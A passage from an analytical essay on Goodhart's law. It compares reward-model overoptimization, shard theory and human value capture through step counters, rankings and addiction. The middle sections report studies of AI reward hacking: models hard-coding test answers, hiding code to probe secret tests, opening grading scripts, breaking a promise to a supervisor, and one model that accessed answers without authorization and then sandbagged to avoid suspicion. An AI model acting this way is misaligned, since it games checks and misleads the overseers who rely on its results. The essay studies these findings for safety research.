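This formula levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves fall, because it describes the best possible use of the data. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy can come close to the ceiling by using a proxy that gives each answer its expected gold score given all the comparisons. A policy's expected gold score then equals its expected proxy score, so optimizing harder never lowers the gold score on average. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse works the same way, but trained reward models are not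 guaranteed to have this property.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. The table gives R², the share of the variation in these peaks that each function of M accounts for. In the noisy runs, random error had reversed about a third of the labels. "Reweighting" means replacing best-of-n with the ideal KL-regularized policy, computed from the sampled answers.

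| Proxy and method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, best-of-n, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, best-of-n, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth in proportion to M or √M is clearly wrong. It is much harder to choose between ln M and √(ln M), because over this range each is nearly a linear function of the other. With clean labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest. Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by increasing the number of questions from 2 to 1,000, so the effect of more comparisons cannot be separated from that of more varied questions. They also used the gold scores to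 help locate each peak, and a developer would not have those scores. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or trained policies.

### Marking down doubtful answers

A developer can also lower the proxy's scores for answers it may be misjudging, for example by training several reward models and checking where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) compared combining their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two rules showed no overoptimization in best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, or about 8.4 nats, while the plain mean did overoptimize when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the last two rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, which did not reduce performance. In Gao and colleagues'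 setting, a KL penalty without an ensemble had brought no benefit.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate a single formula:

adjusted score = −t × ln(average of e^(−score/t)),

where t is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose two reward models give an answer scores of 1 and 3. With t at 10 the adjusted score is 1.95, close to the mean of 2. With t at 0.1 it is 1.07, close to the lower score. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2t. At t = 1 that approximation gives 1.5, and the exact value is 1.57.

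Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because in some cases every member made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining did better than ensembles whose members differed only in the last stage of training. Something similar should hold for a mind whose values check one another, such as Turner's agent. The agent can rely on its other values to reject a plan that one value overrates only if those values don't overrate it too, and values learned from the same experience might.

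Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, need only one reward model. If its typical error on the original model's answers is ε (strictly, the root mean squared error), then its typical error on the chosen answers is at most √n × ε, because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the original model. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 for 100 answers. For 10,000 answers it is 1, the largest possible error, so it guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow at about this rate.

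Their alternative multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that increases linearly with its score above a cut-off, and gives answers below the cut-off zero probability. This is the best policy under a χ² penalty. Extra samples only help the procedure approximate this fixed policy, so they cannot push it further towards the proxy's errors. At the right penalty strength, its worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the smallest that any method can guarantee.

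They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the true goal is a correct answer, so no gold model is needed. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. The results for the cautious method use the penalty strength that worked best.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best of 8,192 | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
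| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The cautious method clearly helped with the weakest reward model, but with the two largest, plain best-of-n did just as well, even when choosing from thousands of answers. Huang and colleagues also report that many of the differences in their wider tests were not statistically significant.

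Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this method is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When it predicts poorly, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so they lower its score. In their tests, Llama-3.2-3B wrote up to 512 answers per problem and OASST scored them. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and then at n = 512.

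| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best. Caution can limit the damage from a bad proxy, but it can't supply the missing information about which answers are correct.

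Yu and colleagues' method still picks the highest-scoring of n options. Its protection comes from a rough estimate of where the scores are unreliable, as in Vivek Hebbar's proposal, and does not depend on contextual values.

### A procedure that maximizes and a policy that may not

Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest proxy score, so it maximizes that score whatever the language model is like. A policy trained with reinforcement learning has no such step built in, and after training it writes its answers without using the proxy. Yet the gold score eventually falls with both methods.

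Defenders of the classical arguments can fairly conclude that Goodhart's law can affect an agent that isn't a maximizer, because selection by an imperfect proxy during training is enough. If a proxy overrates long answers, the network may come to favour length in the contexts where training rewarded it, and this contextual value would contain the proxy's error.

Shard theorists can reply that the curves show the effects of training, not the motives of the trained policy. A policy that merely favors long, confident answers would produce the same bend as one that looks for the proxy's mistakes, so other experiments are needed to determine whether trained policies seek reward. Shard theorists can also point out that moderate pressure improved the answers. A person who picks the best of five ideas applies only 0.8 nats of optimization pressure, though a hundred such independent choices add up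 to 81.

The experiments also leave out much of what the classical arguments are about. When the gold standard is itself a model, the results don't include the ways people misjudge what they see. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The answers are also short, at most 1,024 tokens in Aouad and colleagues' study, and don't act on the world. A bad answer doesn't change the next question, whereas the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem keeps using up whatever its proxy omits. Very rare errors could also go unnoticed, however large, and these matter most when errors are heavy-tailed. Aouad and colleagues scored about a million test answers, too few to reveal a mistake that occurs once in a billion.

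## Whether networks trained by reward exploit proxies without being maximizers

Even if a trained network doesn't maximize anything, the training process may have optimized its behaviour for reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, even if it did so only because the reward was wrong. Pessimists therefore expect trained networks to exploit proxies whatever their own goals are.

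Suppose a coding agent starts out special-casing the tests in 20% of its attempts, by writing the expected answers into the program instead of solving the problem. These attempts pass 90% of the time, and honest attempts pass 50%. Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of attempt by its pass rate, then rescales the probabilities to total 100%. Special-casing makes up 31% of attempts after one round, 83% after five and 99% after ten.

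### How fast an exploit can spread

The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, also describes this example. The change in a trait's share equals the trait's covariance with reward divided by the average reward. In the first round that is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.58, or 11 percentage points. A trait can spread without causing the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a constructed task in which reward depends on the quality of an action, while a second trait merely correlates with quality. The second trait still spread, and the equation closely matched its spread. A trait absent at the start could not spread, however useful it would have been.

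How fast a behaviour grows also depends on how common it is at the start. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's "advantage" is how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour that appears in a share s of attempts gains log-weight in proportion to s times its average advantage. If its rewards are g standard deviations above those of the alternatives, its average advantage is (1 − s) × g, because the behaviour itself raises the group's average. Its log-weight therefore grows in proportion to s × (1 − s) × g.

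If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts in 1% of attempts takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 10%. A behaviour that starts in 0.1% takes about nine times as long as one that starts in 1%. The report compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs and found that starting prevalence and advantage together predicted changes in behaviour better than prevalence alone.

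Training may never reinforce a very rare exploit. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies agents that have to switch to another action after their first choice fails. Training only strengthened the agent's existing tendencies until enough groups of attempts had included a success. Beyond that threshold, the agent discovered the new action and also used it under other rules. In 100,000 groups of eight attempts, an exploit that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would appear in about 800 groups, while one that occurs once in a billion attempts would almost certainly not appear.

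Evaluation-child, a brute-force maximizer, finds the blackboard symbols because he searches for whatever his mother's model rates highest. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, would reach them only if the network sometimes drew something like them. But each round of training also changes what the network tries next, so an exploit the original network would never have attempted could become common through a series of smaller ones, each scoring slightly better than the last.

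### Mislabelled diamonds

A commenter raised the same worry about Turner's proposal to reward a pretrained model for approaching diamonds. The commenter argued that if the people who give the rewards make mistakes, training will favour influences on decisions that match the mistakes over influences that track diamonds, because those that match the mistakes earn reward in cases where those that track diamonds don't.

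Pope doubted that a network would work out how its labels came about, since people don't discover their own reward circuitry by noticing what feels good and have to read neuroscience instead. The commenter replied that the network needs to pick up only a simple pattern in the errors, as the robot hand did when it learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Pope accepted that something like this happens, but he expected the agent to end up with many shards, each with a slightly different idea of a diamond. It might, for instance, prefer cut and polished stones to large slabs because the people rewarding it do.

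Much then depends on how quickly one influence outgrows another. The commenter expected an influence's weight to grow exponentially with the number of labels it matches. Suppose one influence tracks real diamonds and matches 95% of the labels, while another has also learned the pattern in the errors and matches all of them. If each round multiplies each influence's weight by the share of labels it matches, the second can start a thousand times weaker and still catch up after about 135 rounds. Turner imagined giving between 50 and 1,000 rewards, so if training worked this way, it would be a serious problem for his proposal.

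Turner didn't think that networks trained by reward learn to exploit mistaken rewards. He said that people's values clearly don't develop this way, and that rewarding an agent isn't the same as training it to predict labels. He asked for an example of an exploiting shard that the network could learn as early as it learns to seek diamonds. In his account, an occasional mistaken reward strengthens some irrelevant habit, such as turning around near a wall, and the agent still ends up with a strong diamond value among its others.

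Later work on language models supports the commenter's general mechanism, since behaviours in those models do spread according to their advantage, but it doesn't show that an exploiting value would crowd out the intended one. Someone who wanted diamonds could tolerate an error like a preference for polished stones. The commenter's more worrying suggestion was that many imperfect shards might fail in the same situations, as members of reward-model ensembles sometimes did.

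### Reward as a multiplier

Turner's broader reply is that reward is not the optimization target. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, the family of methods to which GRPO belongs, an action changes the network's parameters by

learning rate × reward × (the direction that makes the action more likely).

A reward of 1 moves the parameters twice as far as a reward of 0.5 would in the direction that makes the rewarded action more likely. The reward sets the size of the step, and the network need never observe the reward. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) quotes Turner's example of a robot with a rule such as "if trash-classifier activates near center-of-visual-field, then grab trash". Rewarding the robot for collecting trash strengthens this rule but needn't give the robot any interest in reward.

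Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but these theorems assume that the agent tries every option often enough. Turner points out that if such a guarantee covered people, they would inevitably learn to be drug addicts. Someone who foresees addiction can refuse to try the drug, so the drug's reward never reinforces any behavior.

Systems that plan are a harder case. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, combines a network that evaluates positions with a search through future moves. A critic of Turner's argued that this system does optimize its reward. Searching further corrects more of the network's errors, and the system will give up pieces whenever that makes winning more likely. Turner answered that the system pursues something that was correlated with reward in training, such as winning, rather than the reward signal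 itself. The two hardly differ for a chess program, but they would for a system that could get the signal without winning.

Turner's argument refutes the inference from "training maximizes reward" to "the network wants reward", but the pessimists' argument doesn't use that inference. If writing code that special-cases the tests raises the pass rate, training can make this a habit, and the habit exploits the proxy whether or not the network has any goal involving tests.

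### A mouse with two goals

In 2023, Turner and collaborators published a study of a small network that steers a mouse through mazes. Other researchers had trained the network by rewarding it for reaching cheese, which they always placed in a 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner, depending on the maze. Turner's group found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position. By changing the activity in these channels, they could partly redirect the mouse to other squares.

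This result fits shard theory well. One reward produced at least two goals, neither of which was the reward itself, and the situation determined which one the network pursued. The result also fits the pessimists' account, because the corner was a proxy for the cheese and nothing in training selected against it. Going to an empty corner of a maze does no damage, and the network had no way to detect that it was being scored, whereas a language model that has read about graders can.

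### Cheating on tests

Coding agents are the best place to look for exploitation, because developers train them heavily on tasks with automatic tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its attempts at one set of software tasks and in 30% at a set of AI research tasks, where it could see the whole scoring function.

More recent cases are more elaborate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Højmark and colleagues also studied saved checkpoints from an o3 training run without safety training. In tests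 designed to reveal interest in the grader, the model searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of samples.

Training can produce such behaviour without anyone asking for it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games, each with a different weakness: rules the model must follow only in some contexts, a misleading measure of success, a reward the model can tamper with, and a task in which the model grades itself. Language models trained on these games often learned to exploit the weakness to get more reward.

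These findings show that networks trained by reward exploit proxies, but most of the findings don't show why. A model might have a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, that worked in training. Or it might work out what the grader checks and do that. Either would raise the rate of cheating and could produce METR's large difference between two sets of tasks, since seeing the scoring function might trigger a habit or help the model work out how to score well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour of this kind as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like the product of a general wish to score well.

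A few cases are hard to explain as simple habits. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This required some idea of how an evaluator would react. But one transcript isn't enough to tell how common such reasoning is, and models can also act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

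### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help its users, as long as the grader rewards help. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed. They trained two copies of it, each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. The first copy's documents implied that OpenAI's grader rewards one style of Python code, such as double quotes, and that users prefer another, such as single quotes. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If each copy then writes in the style its grader supposedly likes, the goal of helping users can't be the reason.

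An earlier version of the test failed because its documents covered only one party. A model given documents saying that EU law requires a certain style inferred that OpenAI's leadership must want that style too, so the test couldn't show which party the model was trying to satisfy.

They applied the improved test to four checkpoints of the o3 run, using three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law). For this they made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and the late checkpoint, whichever party the grader was paired with. Preferences among the other three parties changed comparatively little.

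They then replaced coding style with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that wants honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished at all costs. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column divides the odds of breaking it under the first belief by the odds under the second.

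| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did in the 87% condition, so the main change was the fall to 9%. That fall happened even though the documents also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

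A fixed habit of cheating can't easily explain these results, because both copies had the same training history apart from the documents. The results count against Turner's expectation that reward-seeking won't arise spontaneously, at least if the term covers any model whose behaviour depends on what it thinks a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues define it that broadly. Their definition includes a model that pleases its grader to protect some other goal, and it doesn't require the model to value reward for its own sake.

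The trend also varied by task. It was strong on short Python problems and in the promise-breaking task, but weaker and less certain on ordinary programming exercises and on tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma. The researchers had adjusted their method to make the model more likely to recall the invented facts, so we can't infer from the size of the gap how much it would otherwise think about graders. They considered other explanations for the rise, including that later checkpoints learn better from documents, and found none that accounted for it.

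Redwood Research had trained two open models to cheat on tests, and this training also made them follow the grader more on a style feature that has nothing to do with cheating. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the o3 experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and found no rise in grader-following. One attempt with a different model and training run doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

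Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model's reward-seeking may depend on context. The model might go by its sense of what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but think about graders when a task resembles its training. In Turner's terms, this reward-seeking would be a contextual value whose object is the grader's approval. The o3 results are therefore consistent with both grader-seeking and shard theory's account of how values form. But they weaken the hope that values formed this way will be about diamonds or hard work rather than about evaluations of them.

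### Why varied training may favour grader-seeking

If networks can learn either separate habits or a general strategy of pleasing the grader, the mix of training tasks may influence which they learn. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

Training in many environments might favor a general strategy over habits that each suit only one environment. Suppose training lasts 200 rounds, and a strategy's weight is multiplied by 1.05 in each round where it succeeds. The general strategy, "find out what the grader rewards and do it", works in every environment but starts with a thousandth of the weight of each habit. With one environment, both grow by a factor of about 17,000, so the habit stays a thousand times stronger. If the rounds are split evenly among ten environments, each habit gets only 20 rounds and grows by a factor of 2.7, while the general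 strategy still grows by a factor of 17,000 and ends up more than six times as strong as any habit.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows a similar relationship. The less likely reward-seeking thoughts are at the start, the more varied the training has to be before they dominate. The boundary between where they dominate and where they don't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

However, the calculation favours any strategy that works everywhere, including "do what the user asked". If following the grader succeeds in all 200 rounds and honestly doing the task succeeds in 196, following the grader gains only a factor of 1.05^4, or about 1.2, over the honest strategy. Variety in the tasks can explain why one broad strategy replaces many narrow habits, but which broad strategy wins depends on how often the graders are wrong and how common each strategy was to begin with. Training on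 many tasks with accurate graders could even help the honest one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to test such arguments with a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motivations that training could favour about equally, and expects the motivations of real systems to be less clear-cut than any of these. It also mentions a possible remedy, inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed. An honest model can then exploit the grader without going against what its developers want, so its reward falls less far below that of a model that cares only about its score.

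### Objectives that training never satisfies

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, start from a premise that shard theorists would accept. They argue that training never produces a network that fully satisfies its objective, and they divide the shortfall into three parts:

- Approximation error: no network of the chosen design can represent the best possible behaviour exactly.
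- Estimation error: developers have to train on a limited sample of situations.
- Optimization error: training stops before it reaches the best network available, often on purpose.

None of these can be negative, so the network satisfies its objective only if all three are zero, and in practice none of them is. The second is the most troublesome because it changes what the network learns to do. In one example, an image classifier learns to associate insects with foliage and fails when an insect appears against an unusual background. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want.

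Shard theorists conclude from similar facts that arguments about maximizers don't apply to trained networks, but Maier and colleagues still expect Goodhart failures. They argue that developers can't describe the gap between their intentions and the network's behaviour mathematically, so they can't tell it apart from gaps that lead to collapse under strong optimization, or find in advance the point where collapse would begin. They therefore call for a limit on how far anyone optimizes general-purpose AI systems.

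The first half of this argument is sound, so showing that a network isn't a maximizer doesn't show that it's safe. The second half concludes that a collapse is likely because nobody can rule one out, which isn't enough evidence. Kwa and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed, and in some of the best-of-n experiments accuracy was still high when the answer was chosen from thousands. Maier and colleagues have a stronger case about the breaking point, because experimenters have located it by using a second, trusted measure of quality, which developers usually lack for the tasks they care about most.

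Their argument also leaves open where the strong optimization comes from after training. A network with fixed habits will repeat the exploits that worked in training, and most of these will stop working when someone repairs the tests. But a network that works out what its grader rewards can find a new exploit against a grader it has never encountered. When it does this, it is searching for a high score on a proxy, so the classical arguments apply, even if it behaves quite differently the rest of the time.

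## Whether people distort their own values by pursuing proxies

People are shard theorists' main example of minds with contextual values, and they have graders too, such as examiners, employers and step counters. If people often lose sight of what they care about while pursuing a score, then contextual values alone don't protect an agent from Goodhart's law.

### How a step counter can crowd out the opera

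*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a long European holiday that Nguyen's relative took with two old friends. The relative had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But the friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They turned down the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. They could see their step count all day, but had no similar count for operas or conversations.

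The friends missed the opera even though their daily goal was a threshold, not something to maximize. Contextual values may even make this distortion easier, because a reminder changes how often a value is active. Suppose two people go to the opera on 90% of free evenings when they aren't thinking about exercise, and on 30% when they are. If they think about exercise one evening in five, they go 78% of the time. If a wristband makes them think about it 19 evenings out of 20, they go 33% of the time, although they like opera and exercise as much as before.

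Nguyen uses the term value capture for what happens when someone with rich or still-forming values takes a simplified version of them, often a number, from their surroundings and lets it dominate their decisions in some area of life without adapting it to themselves. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that "the simplified version takes over". This resembles Ngo's value systematization, except that an institution has done the simplifying for its own purposes.

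Those purposes explain why a better metric may not help. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only locals could judge it. Distant administrators needed a unit that anyone could apply anywhere. The acre meets that need because it leaves out how many people the land can feed. Nguyen thinks that large institutions' metrics generally have to leave out such details and so rarely make good personal values.

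Using a metric doesn't always lead to value capture. Someone who wants to feel better in their body might aim for a number of steps, check after a few months whether they do feel better, and drop the target if they don't. But Nguyen has heard from many people who started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal. In a subtler case, a researcher sincerely claims to care about truth but judges each paper by its citations. A survey of the researcher's values wouldn't reveal the change. The researcher might not notice it either, because if they use citations to check whether their work is going well, they will find nothing wrong with pursuing citations.

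### Law schools, governments and rats

The best-documented case in Nguyen's paper comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the *US News and World Report* law school rankings. Before the rankings existed, applicants often visited schools, talked to people and read about each school's mission. Some schools specialized in legal research, some in corporate law and others in serving poor communities. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants and found that the rankings came to dominate most applicants' choices. The ranking formula depends mainly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates find jobs. Schools that kept a mission the formula ignored fell in the rankings and lost donations and student interest, and most eventually gave up that mission.

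The schools moved effort from what the formula ignored to what it counted, much as an agent does in Neth's formal model. Their administrators may have done this without changing their values, because the rankings also changed what the schools had to do to survive. Nguyen therefore considers the applicants a clearer case of capture. According to Espeland and Sauder, most applicants seemed to care directly about rank. That is harder to establish than the change in behaviour, because employers care about rank too, so an applicant who follows the list may just be making a sensible career choice.

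The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is less open to this objection. Its committee published the ranking with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to improve their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. But capture need not be harmful. The index combines life expectancy, education and income, so a government that pursues it may do its people a lot of good.

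In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that the same mechanism causes such failures in institutions, brains and evolution. The rats in the title lived in Hanoi, where French colonial officials who feared bubonic plague began paying for dead rats in 1902, and later paid one cent for each tail. Soon people saw tailless rats running through the city, perhaps because catchers had left them alive to breed. Some residents farmed rats for their tails. When the programme ended, they released the now worthless animals, and the rat population surged.

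According to John and colleagues, pressure towards such failures arises when someone rewards or selects others by a proxy and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal. Nobody has to cheat on purpose. For example, some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns race to reach one. One biologist saw 18 newborn opossums reach a pouch with 13 teats. Speed is the mother's proxy for health, but a weaker infant with overdeveloped forearms can beat a healthier rival.

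Pressure doesn't always lead to failure, and a review that collects failures can't show how often proxies work well.

### Drugs and sweeteners

John and colleagues treat addiction as a proxy failure inside the brain. Bursts of dopamine follow unexpected rewards and strengthen the brain connections involved in what the person has just perceived or done. Dopamine acts as a proxy for how worthwhile something is, though it tracks wanting better than enjoyment. Many addictive drugs disrupt this signal directly, so the brain comes to overvalue anything connected with the drug. Repeated use also makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and everything else seems less worthwhile.

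This is close to Turner's account of reward as a multiplier. It also shows a limit to his argument that ordinary minds don't look for inputs that would fool them. People can become addicted by coming across a drug and trying it, without ever searching for the most misleading chemical.

Artificial sweeteners show how far a stimulus can depart from what it normally indicates. Sweetness receptors help an organism judge how nutritious food is. John and colleagues report that aspartame is about 200 times as sweet as ordinary sugar. So 50 milligrams of aspartame sweeten a drink about as much as 10 grams of sugar, but provide about 0.2 kilocalories instead of 40.

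An animal that chose its food by sweetness alone could starve on aspartame. People buy aspartame because they know it is sweet but has almost no calories, so they are using the gap between the proxy and the original goal for a goal of their own. John and colleagues add, however, that heavy use of sweeteners causes other problems. The factor of 200 by which aspartame is sweeter than sugar therefore measures how misleading the stimulus is, not how badly people choose.

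### How people resist

John and colleagues point out that most people, helped by laws and social pressure, restrain impulses to take drugs or indulge other bad habits. Many refuse drugs that they expect to enjoy. Turner attributes this to foresight, but another explanation is that craving comes from a part of the brain that learns mostly from experience. Someone who has never taken heroin may know that it would feel wonderful and still not crave it. Their refusal does show that people, unlike evaluation-child, don't automatically pursue whatever they know would be rewarding. Testing whether people's values can outweigh a craving would require studying former users who stay away from the drug.

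Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, argues that addictive and ordinary desires compete through the same machinery and differ only in their timing. An addictive desire has hijacked a person, in his terms, if they prefer the drug only temporarily. One possible cause is hyperbolic discounting, in which the present value of a reward is

size / (1 + k × delay).

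Suppose k is 1 per day, a night of heavy drinking is worth 50, and being well for a family visit two days later is worth 100. A week before that night, the drinking is worth 50/8, or 6.25, and the visit 100/10, or 10. On the night itself, the drinking is worth 50 and the visit 33. The preference flips one day before the drinking. Anyone who acts before then, perhaps by giving away the alcohol or arranging to be elsewhere, can prevent a choice they don't yet want to make.

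This is precommitment, and Turner's kind man does the same when he stays away from the holiday home. It works because the temptation depends on context. If the drinker preferred drinking to the visit all week, they would never want to stop themselves from drinking. The example shows how precommitment can succeed, but not how often it does. Ainslie adds that people seem to underestimate some of their future appetites, so they may see no need to precommit.

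People also have many goals at once. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, consider this a central defence against proxy failure. Separate circuits in the hypothalamus serve goals such as eating, drinking and mating, and another brain region, the striatum, settles conflicts between them like a "parliament". Each goal is an imperfect proxy for evolutionary fitness, but balancing them approximates fitness better than pursuing one to excess. Addiction and rumination occur when the system gets stuck on a single goal.

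Balancing several goals helps less when their errors are correlated, as with ensembles of reward models. Suppose a person averages five estimates of an option's value, one for each goal, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.45 if the errors are independent, and 0.77 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. John and colleagues describe dopamine as a single signal that combines inputs from across the brain. If so, drugs may be especially dangerous, because a chemical that inflates this signal can distort all the estimates at once, which a single overrated meal can't do.

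People sometimes abandon a metric too. Nguyen took up rock climbing and, like most beginners, tried to climb ever harder routes on the standard scale of difficulty, but ended up exhausted, full of dread and feeling inadequate. Nguyen then looked for elegant routes to climb with as much control as possible, and came home from climbing trips restored and happy. In another case, a blogger was giving a mentor advice when the mentor began to snap her fingers at each helpful remark. The blogger immediately noticed that they were trying to earn snaps instead of solving her problem.

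Both people noticed because they cared about something the score didn't measure, and both could stop when they liked. Others notice but can't stop, as Princeton University found when it tried to halt its grade inflation. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it dropped the policy.

Employers often limit the damage in advance. Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and they reportedly tapped a single key over and over during their lunch hours. John and colleagues argue that many firms pay fixed wages because rewarding measured performance would risk proxy failure. In economists' models, the best incentive is weaker when workers can distort the measure, so these employers practise a kind of mild optimization.

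### Dancing and sugar

Anyone who calls any of this a distortion assumes that the person really wanted something else. The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner questions whether people have a single true set of values that a proxy could diverge from. A person is a physical system that can be described in many ways as an agent with beliefs and desires. A craving might be a desire under one description and a mistake under another.

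Steiner imagines liking both dancing and the taste of sugar. He finds it obvious that he shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home and eat sugar continually. This could be because he has two simple likings and some way of weighing them, or because he has a more detailed set of preferences, one of which is not to live like that. He doesn't think one of these descriptions must be the true one. He adds that people have preferences about how others interpret them, and that he would not want the most detailed description possible.

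The descriptions can still agree about the worst outcomes. Suppose someone has ten free evenings, dances on d of them and eats sweets on the others, and the value of this is

w × √d + (1 − w) × √(10 − d),

where different reasonable descriptions put the weight w anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Dancing on five evenings is then worth 2.24 whatever w is. Never dancing is worth between 0.95 and 2.21, so every description rates it as worse. But they disagree about a change from five evenings of dancing to four. With w at 0.3 the value rises to 2.31, and with w at 0.7 it falls to 2.13. One can call the life without dancing a failure without knowing the person's true values, but there may be no fact about whether the smaller change is one.

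Ainslie and Nguyen offer standards that don't require a full set of true values. By Ainslie's, a proxy has distorted someone's values if their preference for it is temporary. This is true of an addict who wants to quit on most mornings, but not of the friends with the Fitbits if they still prefer steps to opera ten years later. Nguyen instead looks at how life goes for someone who holds a value, and takes boredom or dread as a sign that the value is a bad fit. By this standard, even a lifelong preference can be a mistake. But Nguyen also observes that people whose values have been captured can be wholehearted and energetic, and someone who has happily narrowed their life may feel no dread.

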